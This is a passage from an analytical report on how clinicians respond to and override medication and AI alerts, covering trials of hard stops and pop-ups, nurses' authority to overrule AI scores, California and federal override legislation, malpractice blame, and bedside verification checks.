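The timing of the measurement also matters. HealthExec's *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success* describes a study by McCoy and colleagues of 487 medication alerts for patients with acute kidney injury. Prescribers initially overrode 400 of the alerts (82%), yet they changed or stopped 228 of the drugs (47%) within 24 hours. Even if all 87 alerts that they did not override led to a change, the other 141 changes must have followed an override. So in at least 35% of the overrides,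 the prescriber rejected the alert but still changed or stopped the drug within a day.

That makes the 82% a poor measure of disagreement, though it doesn't prove that the alert had a delayed effect. A doctor may have dismissed it, waited for the next blood test and changed the drug because of the result, as they would have done without the alert. Reviewers judged only 82 of the 487 responses (17%) inappropriate. They also thought that 20% of the alerts should not have appeared. These judgements are uncertain, because the reviewers initially agreed on whether the response was appropriate in only 78% of cases.

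Physicians are sometimes right to override alerts because the alerts are poor. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. This suggests that physicians had good reason to override those alerts, but the figure does not describe the whole system because the researchers picked drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode.

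The override rate for AI alerts also doesn't show whether staff dismissed the right ones. If 80% of a sepsis tool's alerts are false, staff with perfect judgement would override 80% of them. But staff who dismissed 80 out of 100 alerts at random would have the same rate, and would dismiss the alerts for about 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis.

A high override rate shows that an alert often interrupts people without changing what they do at that moment. These interruptions are a burden, and a high rate is a good reason to investigate. To find out whether clinicians are ignoring real danger, the hospital has to review a sample of patients, including some for whom staff followed the alert. Few researchers report the results of such checks. Only 3 of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined gave rates of appropriate or inappropriate overrides. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring alert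 fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This would distinguish an alert that clinicians have stopped heeding from one that was useless from the start.

### Blocking the order

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested the effect of making an alert difficult to override. The alert concerned the dangerous combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The final analysis included 1,971 clinicians, nearly all resident doctors, at two Philadelphia hospitals.

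HealthExec's *AIM Feature: CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* describes a study in which half of the clinicians got what the researchers called a "nearly" hard stop. This was a pop-up message that the software could not process the order because of a potential interaction. Clinicians could get past it by entering that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection, or by phoning the pharmacist. The other clinicians got usual care, in which pharmacists phoned prescribers who had ordered both the antibiotic and the drug it could interact with.

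In the study, a response counted as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. The block clearly changed behaviour, although clinicians still tried to reorder the drug within ten minutes after 43% of hard-stop alerts. Part of the difference may come from the ten-minute limit, because a pharmacist who phoned the prescriber half an hour later could still have prevented the combination.

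The trial ended early because four patients in the hard-stop group got necessary treatment late. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, roughly one delay for every 28 desired responses. The trial's main measure counts such a delay as a success because nobody reordered the drug within ten minutes. If the researchers had looked only at the response rate, they would have reported a fourfold improvement and missed the delays. The response rate also does not measure how many bleeds the block prevented, so it cannot show whether patients were better off overall.

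Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed patients. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, said that none of the four patients came to harm. Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people". Strom told HealthExec that the hospital's ethics board first worried that denying the control group such an obviously useful alert was unethical. The board allowed the trial on condition that someone monitored the patients, and that monitoring revealed the delays.

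Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. Health outcomes and process outcomes, such as whether clinicians ordered the right test, each improved in roughly 80% to 90% of the studies that measured them. Because these are percentages of studies, a small improvement counts as much as a large one. Hospitals may also be more willing to publish a hard stop that worked than one they had to remove.

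Direct comparisons of hard stops with weaker controls are scarce. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that four of the studies compared hard stops with soft stops, and the hard stops worked better in three. In the fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, the two worked about equally well. None of the four compared rates of adverse events, so they cannot show whether other hard stops caused delays like those in Philadelphia.

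The review also found that clinicians worked around hard stops. In one hospital, a hard stop required them to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template. They did not record the purpose more often, and users said they avoided the template. In another study, the researchers suspected staff of entering false data to stay below the threshold for the stop. Clinicians who had to complete a pain assessment often took the fastest route through it, even when this left contradictory information in the record. False entries are worse than an honest override because the next clinician may rely on them. They could also distort the patient's next score from an AI tool that reads the record.

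Hospitals where staff accepted hard stops well credited repeated revisions, quick responses to complaints and staff involvement in the design. One hospital attributed the acceptance to how rarely its hard stop appeared.

### Medication rules and AI scores

A medication rule is based on a general fact, which stays true when a doctor overrides the alert. A doctor who prescribes two interacting drugs because the patient has taken them safely for years does not dispute that they interact. A sepsis alert, however, is an estimate about a particular patient and can be wrong. A medication alert also includes the reason for it, such as the two drugs, which the prescriber can look up. An AI score may combine hundreds of pieces of data, and the clinician often cannot check how they produced it.

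Override rates from medication alerts should not serve as targets or predictions for AI tools. A patient's past tolerance of a drug is a strong reason to override an allergy alert, but there is no real equivalent for a sepsis score.

Hard stops also suit medication alerts better than deterioration alerts. A medication alert usually warns against something the clinician is about to do, so the software can block the order. A deterioration alert usually prompts the clinician to start something. Software could lock the chart until the doctor ordered antibiotics, but with a tool like COMPOSER, about four in five of those orders would be for patients without sepsis. Locking the chart until someone records an examination would be less dangerous, but it may encourage hurried entries like those doctors made in the pain assessment.

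The findings about human behaviour probably carry over better to AI alerts. Clinicians are more likely to notice a window that interrupts them than an icon, whatever software produced it. They will also look for a way round a block on something they think the patient needs. The ten-minute measure in Philadelphia would be just as misleading for an AI tool, because it counted compliance without checking whether it was good for the patient.

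### An icon against a pop-up

A trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center tested two controls with a machine-learning model. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning to Predict Risk* describes the model, which was trained on the records of 3,250 patients who had attempted suicide and 12,695 who had not. The model estimates the risk of an attempt in the next 30 days from diagnoses, medication, past visits and other data. The hospital had already run it in a silent trial.

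*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a suicide risk model in neurology clinics that did not routinely ask every patient about suicide. The model put the risk at 2% or more in 596 of 7,732 visits, involving 561 patients. For about half of these visits, chosen at random, the clinician saw both a pop-up and an icon in the patient's summary panel. For the rest, the clinician saw only the icon. Hovering over the icon opened the same message and options as the pop-up, and clinicians in both groups were free to decline.

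| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. But the 42% overstates the pop-up's effect, because it counts every visit in which the clinician clicked to say they would assess the patient. Only 63 of those 121 visits led to a documented assessment, so the fairer comparison is 22% against 4%. In the other 58, the clinician may have asked about suicide without writing it down, or may have clicked just to clear the screen.

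In the same clinics a year earlier, clinicians had documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. The icon therefore did no better than having no alert, and may have done worse, although the comparison is between different years. The software randomised visits, so the same clinician could get a pop-up for one patient and only an icon for the next. Some clinicians may have started to treat the absence of a pop-up as a sign of low risk, which could explain the result, but the trial did not test this.

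The clinicians declined or ignored 58% of the pop-ups, and it is hard to say that they were wrong. The average predicted risk was about 3.4% in one group and 3.3% in the other. If those estimates were accurate, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide within 30 days, but neither group had a recorded attempt. Some attempts may be missing from the hospital's records, but the model also seems to have overestimated the risk for these patients. The trial was too small to show whether the extra assessments prevented any attempts.

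Clinicians could also leave comments, and did so in 40 of the 596 visits. They described the alert as inappropriate for the patient in only four of these comments. With so few comments, the hospital learned little about why clinicians declined other alerts.

A change at the University of Iowa suggests that a pop-up can get many more clicks than a passive alert without improving care. *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025) describes a rule-based alert about patients who had at least two drugs on hold for more than 48 hours. When the hospital replaced the pop-up with a passive alert, clicks fell from 33,632 to 305 over six months. The median time that such drugs stayed on hold did not change significantly (81.5 hours before the change and 85.6 hours after), and reports of related safety problems did not increase. The study compared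 results before and after the change and had no control group.

The Vanderbilt pop-up prompted clinicians to do something they otherwise seldom did, while the Iowa pop-up reminded them about drugs they restarted at about the same time anyway. A hospital choosing between the two controls needs to know whether its clinicians would usually act without a pop-up, which it cannot learn from click data.

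The wider evidence on passive alerts is limited. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts. All four studies of purely passive alerts reported better prescribing, but none was a randomised trial. Among studies of interruptive alerts, 8 of 12 randomised trials found a benefit, compared with 38 of 43 studies with weaker designs. Weaker designs may similarly overstate the benefit of passive alerts.

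### Control and willingness to use a tool

These trials measured how clinicians respond to alerts that appear whether they want them or not. A separate question is whether people are more willing to use a tool if they know they can overrule it. The best-known evidence on this comes from forecasting experiments outside medicine.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran three studies in which people with an incentive to be accurate chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. People often abandon an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, but participants were considerably more likely to choose this one when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The preference held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Massey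 and Simmons discussed control as the central issue.

People did better when they could adjust an algorithm that usually beats human forecasters, and this can happen because fewer people reject an algorithm they can change. Suppose, as an invented example, that the algorithm's forecasts miss by 10 points on average and people's own forecasts miss by 15. If only 30% of people use a fixed algorithm, the group's average miss is 13.5 points. If 70% use an adjustable version, and their changes increase its average miss to 11 points, the group's average falls to 12.2. If nearly everyone already used the fixed version, letting them adjust it would make the group's forecasts worse.

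Hospital staff may have no choice about receiving an alert, in which case override authority cannot increase the number of people who receive it. It could still affect whether they read the alert, act on it, and support the tool when the hospital decides whether to keep it. Clinicians can also examine the patient, which gives them information that users of a forecasting algorithm may lack. Their overrides can therefore improve on the tool's output as well as make it worse.

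Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, but they found that experienced professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did. If clinicians resemble those professionals, they will be more reluctant to rely on alerts, and override controls might help more. It is equally possible that they would use the controls to return to their own answers, and the tool would change nothing.

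Clinicians say they want this control. The nurse practitioner in the Emory study wanted staff to be able to override a tool's recommendation, and many of the intensive-care clinicians whom Sivaraman and colleagues studied followed only part of the AI's advice. But a stated wish is weak evidence about use, and all the intensive-care clinicians were free to depart from the advice, so the study had no comparison group without that freedom. The Vanderbilt trial also lacked this comparison, because clinicians in both groups could decline the assessment. The Philadelphia trial did restrict the power to overrule, but it measured how often clinicians obeyed a block, which is little evidence of whether they would choose to use the tool.

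A clinical test of the effect would have to keep the alert the same and vary only how much control staff have over it. For example, a hospital could let staff on some wards adjust a patient's risk score by a few points, while staff on other wards saw the same score but could not change it. Researchers would then compare how often each group consulted the score and how often they acted on it when the patient was deteriorating.

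## Who may overrule an alert and who is blamed afterwards

Override controls determine whether a clinician can dismiss an alert, but not how a manager, a senior colleague or a court will treat that decision afterwards. A nurse may be able to dismiss a sepsis alert and still expect to get into trouble for doing so. She has real authority to override it only if her hospital recognises her right to disagree and will support a reasonable decision, even if it turns out badly.

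### The button and the authority to press it

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute that an override button could not have settled. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when a sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that extra fluid might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

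By the time Hart objected, a colleague in charge of him had told him to act on the alert, and dismissing it on the screen would not have withdrawn that instruction. He had no power to order the alternative, and he got a second opinion only because a doctor happened to be within earshot. This is mainly Hart's account. A hospital spokesperson would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff.

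Some nurses can't override automated scores either. Advisory Board (2024) reported that, where automated systems predict outcomes, complications and discharge needs, 40% of nurses said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. National Nurses United's *Risky Business* describes a union survey in which 29% said they could not override the software when they disagreed with its ratings, such as how much care a patient needed. A nurse who can't correct a score can still call a doctor about a patient rated as low risk, but the wrong score stays in the record and may affect how colleagues see the patient or how many nurses the ward gets.

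Clinicians can also have the final say about treatment but not about how they spend their time on alerts. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that decisions remain with its care teams. Mitchell's account and Kaiser's reply can both be true, and the policy is defensible if half the alerts are right, but it prevents nurses from using their judgement to decide which alert can wait.

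### Why disagreement costs nurses and doctors differently

A doctor who disagrees with a sepsis alert can usually decline to order treatment, but a nurse may have to refuse a senior colleague's order or persuade a doctor to write a different one. Rank therefore makes the nurse's disagreement more visible and easier to mistake for disobedience. Rank also matters when an override requires approval. A doctor who phones a pharmacist to get past a hard stop is consulting another professional, whereas a nurse may need permission from the person who assesses her work.

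The two professions also risk different penalties. The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would protect clinicians from penalties including a more burdensome work schedule and a poor performance review, which matter most to staff on shifts. It would also protect them from losing admitting privileges, a doctor's permission to treat patients at a hospital. Many American doctors practise in hospitals that do not employ them, and a hospital can end their work there by withdrawing those privileges.

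Black Book Research, a commercial research company, surveyed 202 nurses about AI in August 2026. Only 38% felt safe overriding it, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. The survey suggests several reasons. Of the nurses surveyed, 57% had to write more to explain exceptions, and 58% said they spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff. About 71% said their hospital could trace activities to individual nurses, and 51% said it used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching.

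As a result, 52% of the nurses had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags, and 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts. A third said they were less willing to report a near miss, an error that could have harmed a patient but did not. Near-miss reports are one way for a hospital to learn that an alert is misleading its staff. If nurses stop filing them, the hospital's figures may improve while the problem remains.

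These percentages are rough. Even with a random sample of 202, the 38% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and nurses who dislike AI may have been more willing to answer. There is also no comparison figure for the 38%. Nurses might feel just as unsafe departing from a paper protocol or a doctor's order, in which case the problem would be the hospital's hierarchy more than its software. The survey included no doctors, so we can't tell from it how much safer they feel.

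Nurses often get no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error, according to Wells and Park (2026). Their report for the AI Now Institute, an American policy research centre, is titled *AI Comes for Nursing* and opens with a fictional nurse who spends a week looking for anyone with the power to override the hospital's scheduling system. The character is based on several real nurses, and El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) describes one of their accounts. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri said that nobody at his site could change the schedules produced by Timpani, a program that more than 130 hospitals of the HCA Healthcare chain use. He said that a team in Nashville controlled the schedules and that staff could reach that team only through the app.

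HCA disputes this. It told El Financiero that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients' needs require it, and that its nurses get 98% of their shift preferences. Both accounts could be true if the leaders have this power but staff don't know it or can't get them to use it. The 98% figure measures how often nurses get the shifts they prefer, so it doesn't show what happens when a nurse asks someone to overrule the program. Scheduling software differs from a clinical alert, but a nurse challenging either one needs to know who has the authority to change the decision.

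The evidence behind the report is thin. The researchers held eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, which *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes as notably more outspoken about AI than most American unions. HCA objected that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable measure of the tool's effect. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how common the experiences are. The nurses' accounts are more useful for identifying ways override authority can fail, which a hospital can look for on its own wards.

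Staff can also try to influence a tool before they have to disagree with its alerts. At UC Davis Health in California, the nurses' contract let their union request a formal discussion before the hospital introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who represented the union, told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers about how quickly nurses had to respond to alerts, and that they treated nurses who asked as resistant to technology. The hospital went ahead with a pilot after the discussion, but dropped the sensor after about a year. Beebe said nurses were noticing the sickest patients sooner than the device did, and the hospital said the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

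### California's two bills

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1979, a bill on clinicians' judgement, and vetoed another, AB 2575. AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), a law firm's summary, it requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to preserve licensed professionals' ability to exercise independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. It also bars them from using AI to perform clinical work that legally requires a licence, or to instruct unlicensed staff to do it.

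AB 2575 dealt with what happens after a clinician disagrees. The table uses the 18 June 2026 version, from the California Legislature's *Health care services* (2026).

| | AB 1979 (signed) | AB 2575 (vetoed), June version |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Providers of care must take reasonable steps to preserve it | State policy that staff be free to use it |
| Retaliation | No specific protection | No punishment "based solely on" overriding or relying on an output |
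| Information for staff | No specific right | Right to request a list of tools, with their uses, risks and limitations |
| Lawsuits | No change to defences | Developers and hospitals could not claim that a failure to override ended their own liability |
| Enforcement | Professional licensing boards | Labor Commissioner for retaliation; health regulators and medical boards for disclosure |

A law can preserve clinicians' judgement without protecting them when they use it. Another law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), describes AB 1979 as requiring steps to ensure that a professional *exercises* independent judgement. Sheppard's wording, the *ability* to exercise it, is closer to how the bill's sponsor described her proposal. On Sheppard's reading, a hospital could comply by giving every alert an override option and telling staff they may use it. A nurse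 whose manager then criticised her for using it could argue that the hospital had failed to preserve her ability to judge, but the law gives her no specific protection from retaliation. Azra Bihorac makes a similar point in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), that judgement stays with the clinician but the protections for disagreeing did not become law.

Nurses' unions supported both bills. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the president of the California Nurses Association argued that nurses catch errors every day before they reach the bedside, and that employers want nurses to stay quiet when machines overrule them. The union also wanted to stop companies from scapegoating the worker who had used the tool.

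Hospitals saw AB 2575 as a threat to patients. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter from a coalition that included physicians and health plans, claimed that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override a system without review. The coalition said a hospital would risk liability if it addressed a clinician's error through discipline or peer review, in which colleagues assess the clinician's work. It also objected to the cost of the disclosure rules, especially for hospitals with little money, and argued that clinicians already have full oversight of care.

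The hospitals' worry about unreviewed overrides has some basis. In Nanji and colleagues' study of medication alerts, reviewers judged only 12% of overrides of kidney alerts appropriate, so a hospital that could never question an override would leave many errors uncorrected. But the June text stated that workers still had to meet the standard of care, the level of skill the law expects of a competent professional. A hospital could therefore have disciplined a nurse who dismissed an alert without examining the patient, provided that this failure was a reason for the discipline. The remaining risk was that she would file a complaint and the hospital would have to prove its reason.

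The proposal also divided the professions. The California Medical Association, the California Radiological Society and the California Society of Pathologists all opposed it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2575*, 2026). Doctors would have gained protection as clinicians, but those with their own practices would also have taken on duties as employers and as users of the software.

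According to Holland & Knight, Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered the "solely based on" test impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. In a hypothetical case, a nurse overrides a sepsis alert, the patient deteriorates, and the hospital suspends her for failing to check the patient again within an hour. The hospital can say that the override was not its only reason. To decide whether the other reason is genuine, the commissioner may have to judge how soon a competent nurse would have returned.

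The April version of the bill would have banned retaliation for overriding or complying with technology more broadly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the word "solely" to narrow the ban after opponents objected. The change gave hospitals more freedom to discipline staff, but it also gave Governor Newsom a reason to reject the bill. He praised its aims and urged lawmakers to return to the subject.

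Two other laws he signed partly help clinicians. SB 947, in force from July 2027, covers software that scores employees. Holland & Knight explains that an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone on the software's output alone and must find other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. A hospital could not punish a nurse just because a dashboard scored her low on following alerts, but her manager's own disapproval might count as the other evidence. SB 503 requires developers to give hospitals documents on a tool's performance, risks and training data. It doesn't give nurses the right to see those documents, whereas AB 2575 would have given them the right to see a summary.

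### Laws elsewhere

Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis or treatment if they act within their licence and personally review all the AI's output before making a clinical decision, according to the law firm Akerman. They must also tell patients that they use AI. The rule keeps a person in charge, but a doctor who approves wrong advice will find it harder to blame the software, because the law required the doctor to review it. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* notes that other states have also made clear that providers keep their independent professional judgement when they use AI.

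The proposed Right to Override Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in October 2025, would require US employers to let clinicians override an AI output in good time when they judge this appropriate for the patient, and to train them in how and when to do so. A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers would advise on the override policy. An employer that punished a permitted override could face a civil penalty of up to $76,987, or ten times that for repeat violations, and the clinician could sue.

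The bill would also require employers to ban the sharing of override data about identifiable clinicians, except in malpractice cases. This would address the monitoring that nurses described to Black Book. A jury might still see a doctor's record of dismissed alerts, even if it was kept out of an annual review. Hospitals could continue to review how well the AI performed.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to let the people overseeing those systems disregard, override or reverse an output, and to help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article spells out what protection a nurse has if her manager objects to an override. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)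 reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. Federal law exempts certain decision support software if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies these conditions. The conditions concern whether clinicians can evaluate the advice but don't give anyone the right to reject it, so a tool could qualify for the exemption even in a hospital where nurses are afraid to override it.

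### Following advice to avoid blame

Clinicians who doubt an alert may follow it anyway because they expect more blame for a mistake if they overruled the software. This defensive deference resembles defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The alert leaves a dated warning in the record, so if the patient is harmed, a lawyer can show that the software was right and the doctor ignored it.

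This fear can change treatment. In the earlier worked example, a doctor who put the risk of sepsis at 7.5% after an alert was right to overrule it, because the treatment threshold was 10%. Suppose the prospect of blame makes a miss feel 18 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, instead of nine times. The threshold falls to 1 in 19, or about 5.3%, so the doctor treats. Of every 1,000 such patients, 925 would get antibiotics without having sepsis. The decision changes even though the alert contains the same information and the doctor trusts it just as much.

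There is little direct evidence of how often clinicians defer to AI for fear of blame. *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) reports the view of Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher at Brown University, that radiologists face growing pressure not to disagree with AI, because an override that turns out to be wrong can be used against them in court. If they defer, patients may have unnecessary scans or biopsies. This is an informed opinion about incentives, not a measurement of what radiologists do. The endoscopists who judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus mostly kept their own answers when the AI disagreed, but no patient could sue them, so such experiments may understate how often clinicians defer at work.

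Following an alert's advice only partly protects a clinician from blame. The sponsor of AB 2575 told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that employers press workers to defer to AI, and that these workers also risk professional and legal blame when the advice they follow fails. A clinician may then become a "liability sink", a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure. The developer built the model and the hospital chose it, but the clinician made the last decision and is the easiest person to identify. A rule that a human always has the final say can make the problem worse if that human has no time to check the advice or no authority to reject it.

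California's Civil Code already stops developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that a clinician's failure to override the system was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between their own conduct and the injury. AB 2575 would have barred this argument. If a court accepted it for a faulty dosing tool, the developer could escape liability altogether, leaving the clinician and perhaps the hospital liable for the harm.

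The bill would not have made clinicians immune. The June text still let defendants present evidence of comparative fault, under which a jury divides responsibility among several parties, finding, for instance, the developer 60% responsible and the doctor 40%. Even after the veto, the superseding-cause argument could fail. Courts are generally less willing to accept it when the later failure was foreseeable, and a company that sells a tool to busy hospitals can foresee that staff will sometimes miss its errors.

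A lawsuit may also affect nurses and doctors differently. An American hospital is generally liable for the negligence of the nurses it employs, while independent doctors usually need their own malpractice insurance. A nurse may be less likely to pay damages herself, but she can still lose her job or face her licensing board, so protecting her only from lawsuits would leave much of her risk in place.

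### A mock jury and a missed brain bleed

Michael Bruno of Penn State College of Medicine and colleagues tested how a radiologist's way of working with AI affects blame. They gave 282 participants a hypothetical malpractice case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

*When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* reports an experiment that randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of a case. In the first, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the second, the radiologist read the scan alone and then again with the AI's result. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both. Nearly 75% of participants who read the first version found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of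 those who read the second. If the groups were of equal size, the uncertainty around this difference of 22 percentage points runs from about 11 to 33 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The second reading may have made the radiologist seem more careful, but the experiment did not examine the participants' reasons. The versions also differed in two ways, because the radiologist in the second version looked twice and did so the first time without the AI. A radiologist who looked twice after seeing the AI's result might get less credit. Even when the radiologist looked twice, more than half of the participants found fault.

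In an earlier experiment by the same team, using the same hypothetical case, mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for agreeing with the AI than for disagreeing with it. That gives clinicians who worry about lawsuits a reason to defer to the AI. Telling jurors about the AI's error rates also changed their views. Error rates matter for sepsis alerts because a juror who sees one ignored warning may not realise that four in five such warnings were false.

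The obvious lesson for a hospital is to have radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's result. This takes more time, and the experiment can't show that it helps patients, because the researchers wrote the scenario so that the second reading failed. If such checks don't catch errors, the hospital would be paying for a procedure that protects its staff in court without detecting more bleeds.

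Mock juries are also a poor guide to how often radiologists would lose real cases. The participants judged a short written case, while a real trial has expert witnesses, cross-examination, evidence about hospital policy and a plaintiff in the room, any of which could outweigh the number of readings. A malpractice plaintiff must also show both that the doctor failed in the duty of care and that the failure caused the injury. Most claims settle before a jury hears them, although lawyers' guesses about juries may affect the settlement.

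Juries may find fault more or less often than individual jurors do. In a California civil trial, nine of twelve jurors must agree. If each juror voted independently and the experiment's percentages held, about 65% of juries would have at least nine votes against the radiologist who looked once, and only about 11% would have at least nine against the one who looked twice. The gap between jury verdicts could be much larger than the 22-point gap between individual jurors. But jurors discuss the case and persuade each other, which could widen the gap or remove it.

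Bruno and colleagues also tested only one kind of error, in which the AI was right and the doctor overruled it. They did not test how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and sent a patient for a harmful procedure, or a nurse like Hart who refused an order based on an alert.

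## Verification steps before acting on an alert

A second reading did not reveal the bleed in the mock malpractice case, and other checks also miss some errors. Laws such as Texas's require clinicians to review AI output personally but don't specify what the review involves. A clinician could glance at the score or do a full examination, and these catch different errors.

### What a clinician can check

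A clinician who doubts an alert can check the data behind it, the patient, the reasons shown on the screen, any source the tool cites, and whether the tool suits this patient. The times in the table are rough estimates for a ward where the patient and the record are close by.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | A loose sensor, a mistyped weight, another patient's blood result | Correct data that the model weighs badly, signs that nobody recorded | A minute or two, but an hour or more for a repeat blood test |
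| The patient | An alarm set off by signs with a harmless cause | Illness too early to show | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Reasons shown | A score that rests on something irrelevant | Reasons that don't match the model's real calculation | Under a minute |
| Cited source | An invented reference, a guideline meant for other patients | Evidence that the tool left out | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Fitness for this patient | Use on a type of patient the developer never tested | Ordinary errors on suitable patients | Seconds if the screen carries a warning, otherwise longer than most alerts allow |

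Software can do some of the input data checks. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of prostate cancer imaging, describes a system that sends uncertain inputs to manual review. Its users must also be able to pass a case to a radiologist when the image is poor or the output doesn't match the scan.

Whether the tool suits the patient is the hardest thing to check at the bedside. A nurse on a night shift can't easily find out whether the developer tested the model on transplant patients. The hospital can look this up once, before it introduces the tool, and have the software label or withhold alerts for groups of patients on whom nobody has tested the model.

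Staff can spot an error in an AI draft and still save it to the record. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, an article in the newsletter rationals, describes a healthy London man who was surprised to be invited to diabetic eye screening in 2025. An AI tool had summarised his hospital visit for tonsillitis as probable angina, added a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, and invented a hospital on "456 Care Road". According to the NHS, a staff member had noticed problems in the draft but got distracted and saved the original version. A nurse later questioned the entry and went through the notes with the patient, who knew he had never had such a diagnosis.

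Omissions are harder to catch than invented facts because they don't appear on the page. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* points out that AI-written discharge documents can be readable and coherent and still leave things out. A reviewer who reads only the summary can't notice a missing allergy. To find it, they must go back to the original record, which takes much of the time the summary saved.

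The time staff spend on checks also depends on how many alerts are false. The tool in the earlier worked example sends 128 alerts per 1,000 patients, of which 32 are correct. Looking at the monitor for one minute after each alert would take staff about two hours. A ten-minute examination after each would take 21 hours, or 40 minutes for every flagged patient who has sepsis. It makes sense to do the quick check first and stop if it reveals a broken sensor, but a working sensor is no reason to skip the examination. Staff may also skip checks that take a long time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer to an algorithm more often when its output is harder to corroborate.

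### Why the information has to be independent

Checking an alert against the same data that triggered it counts the same evidence twice. In the worked example, a flagged patient has a 25% chance of sepsis. If a nurse opens the chart to confirm the alert, she may find a fast pulse and a fever, the same readings that raised the score. If 90% of flagged patients with sepsis have these signs, and so do 85% of flagged patients without it, finding them raises the probability only from 25% to 26%. She may feel much more certain than that because she found what she expected.

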